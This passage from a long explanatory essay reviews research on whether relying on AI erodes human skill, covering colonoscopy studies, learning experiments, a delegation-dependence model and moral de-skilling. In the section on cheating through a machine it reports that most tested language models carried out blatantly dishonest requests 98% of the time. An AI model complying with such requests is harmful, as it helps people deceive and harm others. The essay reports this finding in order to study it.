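The inexperienced doctors found significantly more polyps while they had the system. Afterwards, their combined rate was still higher than at the start, but mainly because doctors who already found more polyps did a larger share of the examinations in the last phase. After adjustment for differences between the doctors, almost no change remained. The experienced doctors showed no significant change at any point. Pedersen and colleagues conclude that neither group gained or lost skill.

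This is the best direct test so far of whether a loss lasts, but it could have missed one. It had no comparison group, and the inexperienced doctors' examinations in the last phase came on average 17 months after those in the first, so these doctors may have been improving anyway, which would hide a loss. Their patients were also older in the last phase, which tends to raise the rate, and this comparison didn't adjust for age. Three of these doctors performed 25 or fewer examinations in that phase. Among the experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes odds ratios as low as 0.76, which would mean a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large as the one in Poland. The system also hadn't helped the experienced doctors find more polyps, so they may have ignored its marks and kept practising the skill themselves.

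Pedersen and colleagues suggest how to reconcile the two results. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when they did badly without it, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. The effect may therefore wear off after doctors stop using the system, which would suggest a lapse in attention more than a lost skill.

A Japanese study makes even a temporary effect less certain. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025) followed one centre for three years after it installed AI in half of its examination rooms. The analysis covered 4,712 patients, half examined with AI and half without. As in Poland, AI stayed in use throughout, yet detection without it did not decline. Doctors who started with high detection rates maintained them, and those who started with low rates showed no significant change. But as Pedersen and colleagues point out, three years is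 long enough for doctors to improve for other reasons. None of the three studies compared its doctors with others who had never used AI, so the results don't show what would have happened without it.

### People who are still learning

The randomised experiments mostly concern skills that people have not yet acquired. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 software engineers to complete a basic coding task with a programming library new to them. All could search the web, and half also had an AI assistant. In a quiz afterwards, the AI group averaged 50% and the other group 67%. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code, a skill people need to check what an AI system has written. According to Anthropic, the AI company where the research took place, the AI group finished about two minutes sooner, which was not a statistically significant difference.

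The engineers were new to the library, so this is evidence of never-skilling. It doesn't show that anyone became a worse programmer, or whether the AI group would have caught up within a week. How they used the assistant also seems to have mattered. Shen and Tamkin distinguish six patterns of use, and in three of them participants stayed mentally engaged and still learned. But participants chose their own pattern, so the differences in learning may partly reflect differences in ability or curiosity.

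Hamsa Bastani and colleagues reported a similar result in 2025 among high-school pupils who practised mathematics with GPT-4. According to *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026), the pupils later did worse on their own, and a version of the tutor that gave structured guidance partly reduced the harm. This too concerns never-skilling, since the pupils were still learning the material.

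Liu and colleagues then ran three experiments with adults they recruited online. In the first, some participants could ask GPT-5 for help with 12 fraction problems. The assistant already had the solutions, so participants could type "answer?" and copy the result. They then lost the assistant without warning and had three more problems to solve. They solved 57% of these and skipped 20%, while people who had worked alone throughout solved 74% and skipped 11%.

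However, the exclusions in that experiment affected the two groups unequally. Liu and colleagues had excluded people who failed an attention check or solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems. This removed 43 of the 163 people who worked alone but only six of the 191 with AI, because weaker participants with AI could pass by copying its answers. In the second experiment, Liu and colleagues used a test without AI to decide whom to exclude, and the gap shrank from 17 points to six, with 71% for participants who had used AI and 77% for the others. The gap was still statistically significant, but the difference in skipping was not. In a third experiment, which used reading comprehension questions, participants who had used AI solved 76% of the final problems and skipped 8%, while the others solved 89% and skipped 1%.

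| Experiment | People analysed | Gap in problems solved | Gap in problems skipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 17 points | 9 points |
| Fractions, fairer exclusions | 585 | 6 points | 3 points |
| Reading | 168 | 13 points | 7 points |

In each experiment, the AI group's extra skipping was about half as large as its shortfall in solved problems. Effort may therefore explain a good part of the result, especially as participants were paid the same whether or not they answered correctly. This is not de-skilling in the usual sense, because adults don't forget how to add fractions in fifteen minutes. The AI group missed some practice and seems to have become less willing to try. Liu and colleagues tested participants immediately, so they don't know whether the effect would have lasted until the next day.

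In the second experiment, people who said they had mainly asked for answers did worst, solving 65% of the final problems. Those who had asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as the comparison group, who had no AI. This doesn't show that hints are harmless, because people chose how to use the assistant and the groups may have differed from the start. The 37 people who had the assistant but said they hadn't used it solved 89%, far more than the comparison group. They were probably better or keener to begin with, even though the groups' scores on the short initial test did not differ significantly. Those who asked for answers may likewise have been less able or less keen.

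In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026) gave 124 people puzzles that involved putting six objects in order by following five logical rules. Participants solved puzzles alone, then worked for 20 minutes with or without optional help, then worked alone again. Each request for help revealed the correct position of one object and deducted a fraction of a point. Wu and colleagues randomly assigned people to help with a small deduction, help with a larger deduction, or no help.

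All three groups improved. People without help sped up by 1.95 correct objects a minute, those with expensive help by 1.66, and those with cheap help by 1.32. This order would be expected if help gets in the way of learning, but the evidence is weak. The difference between cheap help and none passed only a lenient statistical test (one-sided, p < 0.10). In the final phase all groups were equally accurate, but people who had had cheap help took about 112 seconds per puzzle, compared with 92 for those who had had none. At most, this is a mild form of never-skilling, in which people learn more slowly.

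Wu and colleagues also found that people improved more if they spent a larger share of time working alone before asking for help. Once the researchers took this into account, the number of requests for help didn't matter. But participants decided for themselves how long to try first, so the most motivated may have both tried longer and learned more.

Some learners seem to benefit from training with AI. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that doctors who had trained with AI did better in their later colonoscopies than doctors who had trained conventionally. The study was retrospective and included only six doctors, so one or two talented trainees could have produced the difference. Still, this kind of help might plausibly teach people something, because a mark on the screen shows a trainee where to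 look but leaves her to judge what is there, whereas a coding assistant can write the whole program. Wu and colleagues cite a chess study by Poulidis and colleagues in which the effect of AI depended on whether it told players what to do or only directed their attention.

### The accountants who could no longer do the accounts

These experiments were all much shorter than the process Comes has in mind. The closest case on that timescale is an IT service firm that Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues (2018) studied in *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation*. The firm had software for fixed-assets accounting, which means keeping the books on things a business owns for years, such as buildings and machines. The software was not AI, but it did the work automatically and seemed to do it well. A manager later decided to discontinue it.

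*Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) describes a group of accountants who had forgotten how to do several routine tasks after relying on software for more than a decade. According to iTnews' *AI and skillsets*, they could not complete the work without the software, which caused major problems for clients.

Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues (2023), in *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion*, attribute the loss of skill to complacency, both in individual workers and in the organisation. As people relied more on the software, they paid less attention to what the work involved, maintaining their competence and checking the results. An accountant might stop following how a figure was calculated, then stop refreshing her knowledge of the rules, and finally approve the report without looking closely. Workers and managers may not notice this, because while the software runs, the reports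 still arrive on time and nobody has a reason to ask who could produce one by hand.

This is stronger evidence of practical harm than a quiz score, and it suggests that a whole organisation can lose an ability it needs. But it comes from a single firm, with no comparison group and no test of what the accountants could do before they had the software. Over more than ten years, some accountants who knew the work may have left, and newer ones may never have learned it. The firm would still have lost the skill, but part of the loss would be never-skilling rather than de-skilling.

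### What older tools did

Past worries that tools would erode people's skills have often been wrong. Margondai and colleagues cite two reviews, covering 79 and 54 classroom studies, in which calculators improved pupils' mathematical skills. They also cite a review of 57 studies with more than 400,000 older adults, in which people who used technology had a lower risk of cognitive impairment. But they also mention a study in which people who habitually used satellite navigation had worse spatial memory and a faster decline in it over three years.

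Of the two sets of reassuring findings, the calculator studies are more relevant because they tested a skill that the tool could replace. Older adults who use computers may have been healthier to start with, and someone can forget how to read a map without any general mental decline. Margondai and colleagues suggest that generative AI may differ from earlier tools because it can take over composing a thought, as well as storing information and calculating. They call this a hypothesis with limited early support.

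### From polyps to floods

The experiments on code, fractions and puzzles gave people problems that were already framed. Liu and colleagues' reading test comes closest to interpretation, but each question still had one correct answer. An endoscopist knows that she is looking for polyps, and a laboratory can later tell her whether she found an adenoma. The officers in the control room, however, have to work out what kind of event they are facing, and may not learn the answer for days. Richardson and colleagues count framing a problem and not settling on an answer too soon among the features of skilled thinking.

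Studies of pilots give some reason to think that interpretation is especially vulnerable. Margondai and colleagues cite 2014 research by Casner and colleagues, in which automation left pilots' manual skills largely intact but weakened their ability to keep track of the situation, diagnose failures and decide what to do next. The officers need much the same abilities. However, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori cite another study in which pilots' manual skills also declined.

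An endoscopist may examine several patients a day, but a city has only a few bad storms a year. Control room officers therefore had little practice at interpreting major emergencies even before they had a system, and may have had less skill to lose. But they have no equivalent of the adenoma detection rate, so their skill could decline for years before anyone measured it. The accountants' decline went unnoticed even though accounts can be checked.

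A loss of skill would not necessarily narrow a group's interpretations. Six officers who had forgotten how to read raw messages might make six different bad guesses, which would increase variety. Variety would fall if they all gave up and accepted the heading on the screen. None of these studies counted how many explanations people considered or timed how long they held on to a wrong one, so Liu and colleagues' findings on persistence may be more relevant to the control room than their findings on fractions. To find the burst main, an officer has to keep looking after she has a plausible answer, and someone who is used to instant answers might stop sooner.

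## Why might small differences in early reliance end in lasting dependence?

In most of these experiments, the researchers decided who got help and when it stopped. At work, people largely decide how much to hand over to the system, and they may hand over more as their own results fall behind the system's. Skill and reliance then affect each other, a loop that Huang and Vishnoi (2026) modeled mathematically. In their model, two people who start equally skilled can end up far apart because one used the system a little more at the beginning.

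### The two equations

Suppose recruits to the control room train on messages from past storms. They sort the messages by cause, with or without the system, and a trainer who knows what happened marks the result. In the model, two numbers describe each recruit. Skill, θ, runs from 0 to 1 and measures how well she does alone. The delegation level, p, is the share of tasks she hands to the system, which has a fixed skill, θₐ. The penalty on each task is the square of the shortfall from perfect skill, so it is 0.6² = 0.36 when a recruit with skill 0.4 does the task herself and 0.5² = 0.25 when she hands it to a system with skill 0.5.

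Skill changes at the rate

dθ/dt = θ(1 − θ) × [(1 − p)(1 − θ) − Δpθ]

and delegation at the rate

dp/dt = κp(1 − p) × [(1 − θ)² − (1 − θₐ)²].

In the skill equation, (1 − p)(1 − θ) represents learning. It multiplies the share of tasks the recruit does herself by the skill she still lacks, because someone who makes more mistakes has more to learn from them. The term Δpθ represents forgetting, which increases with the share of tasks she delegates and the skill she already has. Δ sets how fast unused skill decays. The factor θ(1 − θ) slows both learning and forgetting when her skill is near 0 or 1.

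The bracket in the delegation equation compares the recruit's penalty with the system's. She delegates more when hers is larger and less when it is smaller. κ sets how quickly she responds, and p(1 − p) keeps the share between 0 and 1.

### One end state or two

Suppose first that a supervisor fixes the delegation level. Skill then stops changing when learning and forgetting balance, which happens at

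θ = (1 − p)/(1 − p + Δp).

With Δ = 2, a recruit who must delegate 30% of her tasks settles at a skill of 0.7/1.3, or about 0.54. She settles at 0.82 if she must delegate 10%, and at 0.33 if she must delegate 50%. Delegation lowers the skill she settles at, but her starting point doesn't affect it.

If a person chooses her own level of delegation, there are two stable end states: full skill with no delegation, and no skill with full delegation. A boundary separates the starting points that lead to each.

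That boundary contains a single point where nothing changes. The recruit's skill equals the system's there, so she has no reason to delegate more or less, and she practises just enough to make up for what she forgets. With a system skill of 0.5 and Δ = 2, her skill at this point is 0.5 and she delegates a third of her tasks.

But the balance is fragile. If her skill rises slightly, she does better than the system, so she delegates less, practises more and improves further. If it slips slightly, she delegates more, practises less and gets worse. Mathematicians call such a point a saddle. On a horse's saddle, a marble placed on the line from front to back rolls to the middle, but one placed slightly to either side falls off that side. The boundary corresponds to that line and consists of the combinations of skill and delegation from which a recruit would arrive exactly at the balance point.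 It slopes upwards because a more skilled recruit can delegate more and still avoid lasting dependence.

### Two recruits

Take a system with skill 0.5, and set κ = 3 and Δ = 2. Nora and Tom both start with skill 0.4, but Nora delegates 10% of her tasks and Tom 30%. Putting Nora's numbers into the equations gives

- skill: 0.4 × 0.6 × (0.9 × 0.6 − 2 × 0.1 × 0.4) = 0.110 per unit of time
- delegation: 3 × 0.1 × 0.9 × (0.36 − 0.25) = 0.030 per unit of time

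and Tom's give

- skill: 0.4 × 0.6 × (0.7 × 0.6 − 2 × 0.3 × 0.4) = 0.043 per unit of time
- delegation: 3 × 0.3 × 0.7 × (0.36 − 0.25) = 0.069 per unit of time.

Both recruits learn and start to delegate more, but Nora learns more than twice as fast and her delegation grows less than half as fast. The table continues the calculation from the equations in steps of half a time unit. The recruits are invented for illustration.

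| Time | Nora's skill | Nora delegates | Tom's skill | Tom delegates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 10% | 0.40 | 30% |
| 0.5 | 0.46 | 11% | 0.42 | 33% |
| 1 | 0.50 | 12% | 0.43 | 36% |
| 2 | 0.58 | 12% | 0.44 | 41% |
| 3 | 0.63 | 9% | 0.43 | 46% |

Nora's skill overtakes the system's after about one time unit, and she then delegates less. Tom's skill peaks near 0.44 (about 0.43 with smaller steps) and then falls for good. If a supervisor had held Tom's delegation at 30%, his skill would have risen to 0.54 and also overtaken the system's. It never does because he keeps delegating more while it is still rising.

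If we use the same equations to trace the boundary back from the balance point, it falls at about 24% reliance for a recruit with skill 0.4. A recruit who starts at 23% would therefore end with full skill, while one who starts at 25% would lose all of it. The two would look alike for a long time while both were near the boundary.

An urn that starts with one ball of each colour can settle at any share, but in this model almost everyone ends at one of two extremes. The basic equations also leave out the urn's randomness, so the outcome depends entirely on where a person starts. When Huang and Vishnoi added random error to people's judgements of the system's advantage, chance decided some cases close to the boundary, but the switch from one outcome to the other remained sharp.

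### Why a better system can do more harm

In the model, a better system makes more starting conditions lead to dependence. A recruit starts to delegate less only after she becomes better than the system. The better the system is, the longer that takes, and she delegates more and more in the meantime.

The delegation level at the balance point is (1 − θₐ)/(1 − θₐ + Δθₐ). With Δ = 2, it falls from 0.33 to 0.11 when the system's skill rises from 0.5 to 0.8. Huang and Vishnoi prove that the whole boundary moves down as the system improves. Nora, who did well with the weaker system, would start above the boundary with the stronger one. From the same initial skill of 0.4 and delegation of 0.1, her skill would rise to a little above 0.5, far short of the system's 0.8, and then decline.

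She would also have less warning with the better system. Huang and Vishnoi compare each assisted learner with the same learner working alone, and prove that any advantage from the system is permanently gone by the time the unassisted learner matches the system's skill. According to their equations, a recruit who starts at skill 0.4 and works alone takes 0.74 time units to match a system with skill 0.5, but 5.1 to match one with skill 0.8. The better system can therefore look like a good choice for about seven times as long.

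How quickly people adjust their delegation to the latest results also affects their risk of dependence. Adjusting quickly makes dependence more likely for a recruit who is worse than the system, but less likely for one who is already better, because she cuts back her delegation sooner.

### How lasting is the dependence?

Tom could still reverse his dependence, but doing so gets harder as his skill falls. At a skill of 0.4, he would have to cut his delegation below about 24%. At 0.2, he would have to cut it below about 7%, though by then he is handing over most of his work. This growing difficulty of reversal is characteristic of lock-in.

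In the model, however, Tom's loss of skill is reversible. If someone switched the system off, he would have to do everything himself, and his skill would rise from 0.05 back to 0.5 in about four time units. His dependence lasts because at every moment the system does better than he does, so he never has a short-term reason to practise. The accountants who lost their software could not choose to keep relying on it.

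Modellers disagree about how slow recovery would be, among other things. *The enrichment paradox* (2026), which models delegation and capability with different equations, describes a dependent state in which recovery is "prohibitively slow". It also places a sharp threshold at a system capability of about 0.85, below which people stay autonomous. Huang and Vishnoi's equations have no such threshold. In their model, any imperfect system, however weak, can keep an even weaker person dependent, and improving the system shifts the boundary smoothly.

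### What the result depends on

Huang and Vishnoi assume that practice without help eventually leads to perfect skill. A patient learner will therefore eventually outperform any imperfect system, so the long-run harm follows partly from how they set up the comparison. Their assumption may be a fair approximation for well-understood school mathematics, but it is a poor one for rare events such as a city's worst storms. Suppose an officer who never delegates can reach a skill of at most 0.7, and the system has a skill of 0.8. She would never overtake it, so delegation would always rise and dependence would be certain. Yet her work would end up better than anything she could have done alone, with a penalty of 0.04 instead of 0.09. Dependence would be a problem mainly when the system was down or handled an event badly.

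Those nights are hard to see in the model because it gives the system a single level of skill. Huang and Vishnoi checked a version in which skill varies from task to task, and found that an equivalent fixed level can replace it. By that rule, a system that is perfect on nine storms out of ten and useless on the tenth counts as having a skill of about 0.68. This is enough to work out how much people would delegate on average. But a sensible officer might let the system handle river floods and keep the unusual cases for herself, and the equations can't represent that choice because they treat all tasks as comparable.

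Officers also need someone to mark their work, because they adjust how much they delegate by comparing two penalties, and calculating a penalty requires knowing the right answer. The trainer knows it for past storms, but nobody knows it on the night of a new one, and for some events people never agree on an answer. If officers judged their own readings by whether they matched the heading on the screen, the system would appear perfect by definition. Huang and Vishnoi's equations allow for people who misjudge the system, and overestimating it enlarges the range of starting points that lead to dependence. If its perceived skill is 1, delegation can never fall, and everyone who starts with any delegation ends up dependent. Officers with no feedback might instead keep their existing habits, which would bring back the single stable skill level of fixed delegation.

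There is some evidence that people don't delegate quite as the model assumes. Zhang and Deniz (2024) found that workers rely more on AI advice for harder tasks, where the AI is less accurate. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026) cite this finding in *Delegation and Verification Under AI* as one of the puzzles that motivate their related model of a single decision to delegate. The finding doesn't necessarily contradict the rule, since people also do worse on harder tasks and the AI may still outperform them. But it could equally mean that people delegate whatever feels difficult without comparing results, in which case the second equation would be wrong.

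### Robustness checks

Huang and Vishnoi changed the model in several other ways to see whether the two end states would disappear. They used different penalties for mistakes, gave people two skills that decay at different speeds, and let the system improve over time. Two end states remained in each case, although for the more complicated versions they showed this with simulations and did not prove it.

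Another variation lets people learn from the answers they receive, which raises skill in the worse outcome and narrows the gap between the two. If people learn from the system's output as fast as they forget, and the system's skill is 0.8, someone who delegates everything keeps a skill of 0.4 instead of dropping to zero. A group that ended in the worse outcome would therefore keep some of its skill. Richardson and colleagues' doubts about learning from finished products suggest this effect may be small, but nobody has measured it over a long period.

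In another version, the quality of the system's output depends partly on the user's skill, as when an experienced officer asks better questions and spots a bad summary. The more the output depends on that skill, the weaker the pull towards delegation. If the output is only as good as the user, the pull disappears, and this mechanism no longer turns small early differences in reliance into lasting dependence.

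These checks show that the result doesn't depend on one particular formula. But every version still assumes that delegation erodes skill and that people delegate more when the system does better. The evidence for the first assumption is still mixed for experienced people, as the colonoscopy studies showed. If experts lose little or no skill when they delegate, Δ is close to zero for them and the region that leads to dependence becomes very small.

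### When people copy one another

Tom and Nora each look only at their own results, but in a real control room they would also look at each other's. Frigerio, Caruso and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption*, model a group in which people tend to copy colleagues who do better. As before, practice builds skill and reliance erodes it. In their model, AI-assisted work also loses value as more people produce similar work with the same tools, which slows adoption. Two stable end states, one with little AI use and high skill and the other with heavy AI use and low skill, appear only if the erosion of skill outweighs this loss of originality.

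Even then, individual differences weaken the trap. Frigerio and colleagues measure the benefit of AI on a scale where unaided work at full skill is 1. When they treated everybody as having the average skill, both end states were possible for any benefit between about 0.33 and 0.92. When they tracked individuals whose skills adapt about as fast as their habits change, the range shrank to roughly 0.79 to 0.96. With still faster adaptation, it vanished. People who keep working unaided stay skilled and continue to do well, which gives others a reason to copy them. A control room that includes someone like Nora might therefore be harder to trap than a recruit training alone. However, the group becomes divided, with a few people keeping the skill and the rest depending on the system.

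Lambiotte (2026), in *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption*, uses a closely related model without the originality brake to study how groups become dependent on AI and how they recover. A group of experts adopts AI only if its benefit is above 1, the point at which it beats expert work. With Lambiotte's standard settings, a group that has lost its skill goes back to working without AI only if the benefit drops below 0.32. Between those values, whether a group uses AI depends on its history, so a period of low prices could lead people to rely on AI and to keep relying on it after prices go back up.

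In Lambiotte's model, someone who stops using AI starts with almost no skill and has to rebuild it before others will want to copy her. The threshold for going back therefore depends on how fast people relearn, not on how fast they forgot. Doubling the speed of relearning raises the threshold from 0.32 to 0.49. If this holds outside the model, experiments that measure only how much skill people lose omit the speed of relearning, which determines whether they can recover it.

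These models support Huang and Vishnoi's result less than their number suggests, because they start from much the same assumptions about practice and disuse. Models with different equations can produce different outcomes. In *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues (2026) separate reasoning about new problems from accumulated knowledge, and let AI affect both. Depending on how strong they assume the effects in the model to be, ability may decline smoothly, lose its stable level suddenly, or rise and fall in cycles. They call irreversible decline caused by AI a "modeling hypothesis", and that description fits all the work discussed here.

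### What would refute the model

Huang and Vishnoi propose a procedure for fitting their equations to real people, but they have demonstrated it only on made-up data for one learner over four periods of 50 tasks each. A researcher would record what share of tasks the learner delegates, how well she does alone and how well the system does alone, then estimate Δ and κ from the changes between periods. If the learner chose which tasks to do alone, she might keep only the easy ones, so the researcher has to include randomly chosen tasks without AI and score her on those.

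Once fitted, the equations say on which side of the boundary each person stands, and Huang and Vishnoi derive three predictions from this:

- People above the boundary will delegate more over time and get worse at working alone, while those below it will delegate less and improve.
- Small changes in early reliance, such as getting access to the system a few weeks later, will alter the outcome for some people near the boundary.
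- A more capable system will lower the boundary, so that some people who would have kept their skill with the old system lose it with the new one.

It would count against the model if a person's side of the boundary did not predict her later unaided performance, if early reliance made no difference between people who began with the same skill, or if the boundary did not move when the system improved. The prediction about early reliance is probably the easiest to test, because an employer could randomly assign new recruits to get the system at once or after three months, then test everyone without it a year later. A lasting gap might only reflect the later group's three extra months of practice. If delegation were fixed, such a gap would close with time, whereas the model predicts that it will widen for some recruits.

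None of the experiments on code, fractions or puzzles followed people long enough to see whether small early differences in reliance led to lasting dependence, and the colonoscopy studies did not record how much each doctor relied on the marks. The model shows how a small early difference could grow, but we don't yet know how often this happens.

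## Does handing over moral decisions weaken moral skill?

Tom and Nora practised finding the cause of a flood, but officers in a control room also have to decide who waits. Suppose they have one crew left and two urgent calls, one from a care home with water rising inside and one from a family of five in a bungalow. The system scores the family 81 for urgency and the care home 78, so the crew goes to the family. That may be the right choice, but nobody in the room compared the two calls. If the system makes such decisions every night, the officers may get worse at making them.

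In *Artificial Intelligence Decision Making and Moral Deskilling*, Brian Patrick Green traces the worry about moral de-skilling to a 2015 paper by Shannon Vallor. Vallor had already made the argument about soldiers in *The Future of Military Virtue* (2013).

### Vallor's argument

Vallor starts from virtue ethics, a tradition going back to Aristotle that puts character at the centre of morality. In her example, a learner becomes honest by copying someone who already is and by telling the truth many times. Eventually she can see whom to tell, when, how and how much in a particular situation. Aristotle called this ability practical wisdom. Moral skill is the know-how involved. Someone can have the skill and still lack virtue, for instance if she acts well only when it benefits her, but without the skill even good intentions go wrong.

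The argument then runs as follows:

1. People acquire moral skill by practising it, with correction from others who already have it.
2. Practice needs occasions, meaning real decisions with something at stake.
3. Automation removes those occasions.
4. So people who had the skill lose it, and newcomers never acquire it.

Vallor assumes, for the sake of argument, that robots will one day use force with fewer errors than the best-trained soldiers, and without anger or fear. Her conclusion would still hold, because it concerns the effect on people.

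She also doesn't think that keeping a human supervisor helps much. A supervisor who can veto a weapon's decisions may have a fraction of a second to do so and may be watching dozens or hundreds of drones. To overrule a decision well, supervisors also need to have made many similar decisions themselves, and in an automated force nobody makes them any more.

Vallor argues that moral skill lets people see the right course quickly, without working it out from principles. This is her answer to the possible objection that soldiers under fire rarely reflect on anything. She admits that not every officer has this skill, but the danger comes when nobody in the chain of command has it.

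### Where the argument could fail

*Moral Skill and Artificial Intelligence*, an Australian National University research plan directed by the philosopher Seth Lazar, argues that people probably need practice to learn moral judgment, though it considers the possibility that reading and arguing are enough. To judge well, people have to notice the morally relevant features of a situation, and they are unlikely to learn to do this without experience. For example, an officer may have read that frail people need help early in a flood, but still not think of it when a message says only "fourth floor, lift out".

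Moral skill does seem to require practice, but practice isn't enough without feedback. An endoscopist learns from the laboratory whether she was correct. But an officer who always sends crews first to whoever complains loudest will receive few complaints, because he has satisfied the people most likely to make them. He could do this for twenty years, growing more confident without getting any better. Where nobody corrects moral decisions, people may have little moral skill to lose by handing them to a system.

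The harm also depends on how general moral skill is. Officers keep promises, settle their children's quarrels and decide whether to report a colleague, all without a ranking system. If moral skill is a single general ability, a system at work removes only a small part of their practice and should do little harm. If the skill is specific to the job, such as knowing how to share out too few crews fairly, the system might remove nearly all the practice, but the loss would stay within the job. Vallor's argument about soldiers relies only on job-specific skill, since civilians have no occasion to practise restraint in using lethal force. Automation would have to cover much of daily life to make people worse at morality in general. The Australian National University plan describes such a scenario, in which software chooses between conflicting commitments, helps to bring up children and advises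 on messages to friends.

Automation doesn't always remove the occasions for practising moral judgment. When people are free to choose, many keep the decision, as most participants did in the donation experiments described below. At work, though, the employer usually chooses whether to automate, and the officer gets the ranking whether she wants it or not. Automation also moves moral decisions to other people. Somebody has to decide how many points a care home receives, and that is as serious a moral question as any the officers faced. But a few people answer it once, whereas six officers used to answer it every night. Vallor considers whether programmers could acquire the skill in the soldiers' place, and asks what practice they would get it from. She thinks studying ethics textbooks wouldn't be enough, and doubts that war games and simulators carry enough moral weight.

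Even where the occasions do disappear, only research can settle how much skill people lose. Vallor herself calls de-skilling "an empirical question" that depends on the context. The evidence on technical skills was mixed for experienced people and more consistent for learners, so the more likely danger may be that new officers never acquire the moral skill. Charles Ess, a philosopher who writes about technology, imagines an extreme case in which people don't miss their autonomy because they never learned what it was to pursue it.

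Researchers have produced much more argument than data on moral skill itself. *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026) found that conceptual and narrative papers dominate the literature. It mentions one quasi-experimental classroom study, which found a modest link between AI and students' development.

Any future study will also have to separate the effects of software from the effects of rules. Vallor acknowledges that an army can replace moral reasoning with legal templates and decision trees, which don't require a machine. Control room staff who follow a rigid paper protocol might lose as much skill as those who use a ranking system.

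Vallor also thinks technology can build moral skill. Computers took over filing and copying from many office workers and left them with more demanding work, and she thinks something similar could happen in morality. A system could point out morally important features of a battlefield that a soldier might miss, or show him how his pattern of decisions compares with the standards of restraint he is supposed to meet. In the control room, a monthly report might show that crews took forty minutes longer to reach callers who spoke little English. The officers would then get the correction they never got from ordinary practice, and might become more morally skilled than they were before the system arrived.

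### Three effects that resemble moral de-skilling

Suppose an officer sends the last crew to the wrong house, then shifts the blame to the system by telling the inquiry that it ranked that house first. Another officer defers to the system and lets the care home wait because its recommendation looked reasonable. A third, who wants to avoid a long night, cheats through the system by telling it to "minimise overtime", knowing that it will drop the calls from the hill.

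All three might judge well if they had to decide alone the next morning. But their behaviour could lead to moral de-skilling if it went on for years, because each of them is skipping some practice. To show this, researchers would have to test people's moral judgement without the system and against a comparison group, as they would for technical skill.

Moral judgment is hard to score because people often disagree about the right answer. It may be easier to test whether they notice what matters. For example, a researcher could mix 200 messages with one from a home dialysis patient whose power has failed, and count how many officers pick it out.

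### Cheating through a machine

In 2025 Nils Köbis, Zoe Rahwan and colleagues published 13 studies with more than 8,000 participants in the journal *Nature*. In their main task, a participant rolls a die and reports the number, and a higher number earns more money. Someone who rolls a two can tell the truth for €2 or lie for up to €6. Some participants reported the number themselves, while others had a machine report it and told the machine what to do. PsyPost's *People are more likely to act dishonestly when delegating tasks to AI* gives the share who behaved honestly in each case:

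| How people reported the number | Honest |
|---|---|
| They did it themselves | 95% |
| They gave the machine explicit rules | about 75% |
| They trained the machine with examples | about 50% |
| They set the machine a goal | 12–16% |

In *Tempted to cheat?*, an interview from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, Rahwan suggests that the machine acts as a buffer between people and the lie. A goal such as "maximize profit" also lets them avoid stating the lie. In the die task, three of the four language models the team tested carried out blatantly dishonest requests 98% of the time when they had no extra safeguards. Human agents fully complied with such requests only 25 to 40% of the time.

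The effect is large, but it doesn't look like a loss of skill. If people could no longer recognise a lie, having to write it down as a rule wouldn't have deterred so many of them. They seem to have recognised it and chosen the option that let them avoid thinking about it. Later work led by Neele Engelmann, which Köbis describes in the same interview, also suggests this. Explaining how the system worked did not reduce cheating, but people were less likely to choose a setting called "maximize cheating" than one called "maximize profit". The label probably reminded people of something they already knew, since it could hardly have taught them a moral skill in a few seconds.

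The studies also give some reason to doubt that people will readily delegate such tasks. When delegation was optional, about half chose it. In separate studies, after trying the task both ways, about 75% of participants said they would rather do it themselves in future. But this was a stated preference about small, tedious tasks, and people with a thousand messages to get through may feel differently.

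### Handing over the decision and the blame

Hüholt and Szech (2026), in *Trusting machines with morality*, ran two experiments with 5,639 people in which lying earned nothing. Participants chose between two donations. By default, $5 would go to a charity to give one child a mosquito net. If they switched, $7 would go to another charity to give seven children vitamin A supplements. Both donations lower the risk of death for children under five. In the version with real consequences, the researchers paid out one donation in ten. Before choosing, participants could hand the decision over, some to an AI and others to another participant.

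In the first experiment, with 800 participants, mostly students, 17% handed the decision to the AI and 6.75% to the other person. In the second, with broader samples from Germany and the United States, the shares were 27.8% and 18.3%. These results are surprising because surveys usually find that people don't want machines to make moral decisions. People may object less when the machine would spare them from making a decision themselves.

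Hüholt and Szech suspect that people were shifting responsibility. Those who delegated felt less responsible, by about three quarters of a point on a five-point scale, and the gap was larger when they delegated to an AI. But participants chose whether to delegate, so those who already felt less responsible may have been more willing to do it. A better test made the donation real for some people and hypothetical for others. When the money was real, delegation to the AI rose from 25.9% to 29.7%, while delegation to a human fell from 20.7% to 15.9%. People who could delegate to the AI also rated its moral ability slightly higher when the money was real (2.81 against 2.63 out of 5). Hüholt and Szech think these people were talking themselves into trusting the AI.

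The differences are small, and the reasons participants gave in the first experiment don't fully match Hüholt and Szech's explanation. Of those who chose the AI, 44% said it would make a better decision and only 19% said they wanted to hand over responsibility. Among those who chose a human, the figures were 4% and 44%. If the explanation is right, "a better decision" was often an excuse. But some people may have believed the AI would decide better, although the researchers had told them nothing about how it worked.

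The experiments measured people's willingness to hand over a moral decision and how they felt about having done so. Participants made a single decision, and nobody tested how well they judged later cases alone.

### Taking a machine's advice

People who keep the authority to decide may still hand the decision to a machine in effect, by following whatever it recommends. Philosophers distinguish between deferring to an adviser, which means believing something because the adviser said it, and being persuaded by reasons one has assessed oneself. People practice moral skill when they assess reasons, but not when they defer.

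Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, tested which of these two things people do, using everyday dilemmas. In one, somebody has promised to sell an uncle a laptop for $200, then learns that a stranger would pay $300. Participants marked what should be done on a 100-point scale from the selfish option to the altruistic one.

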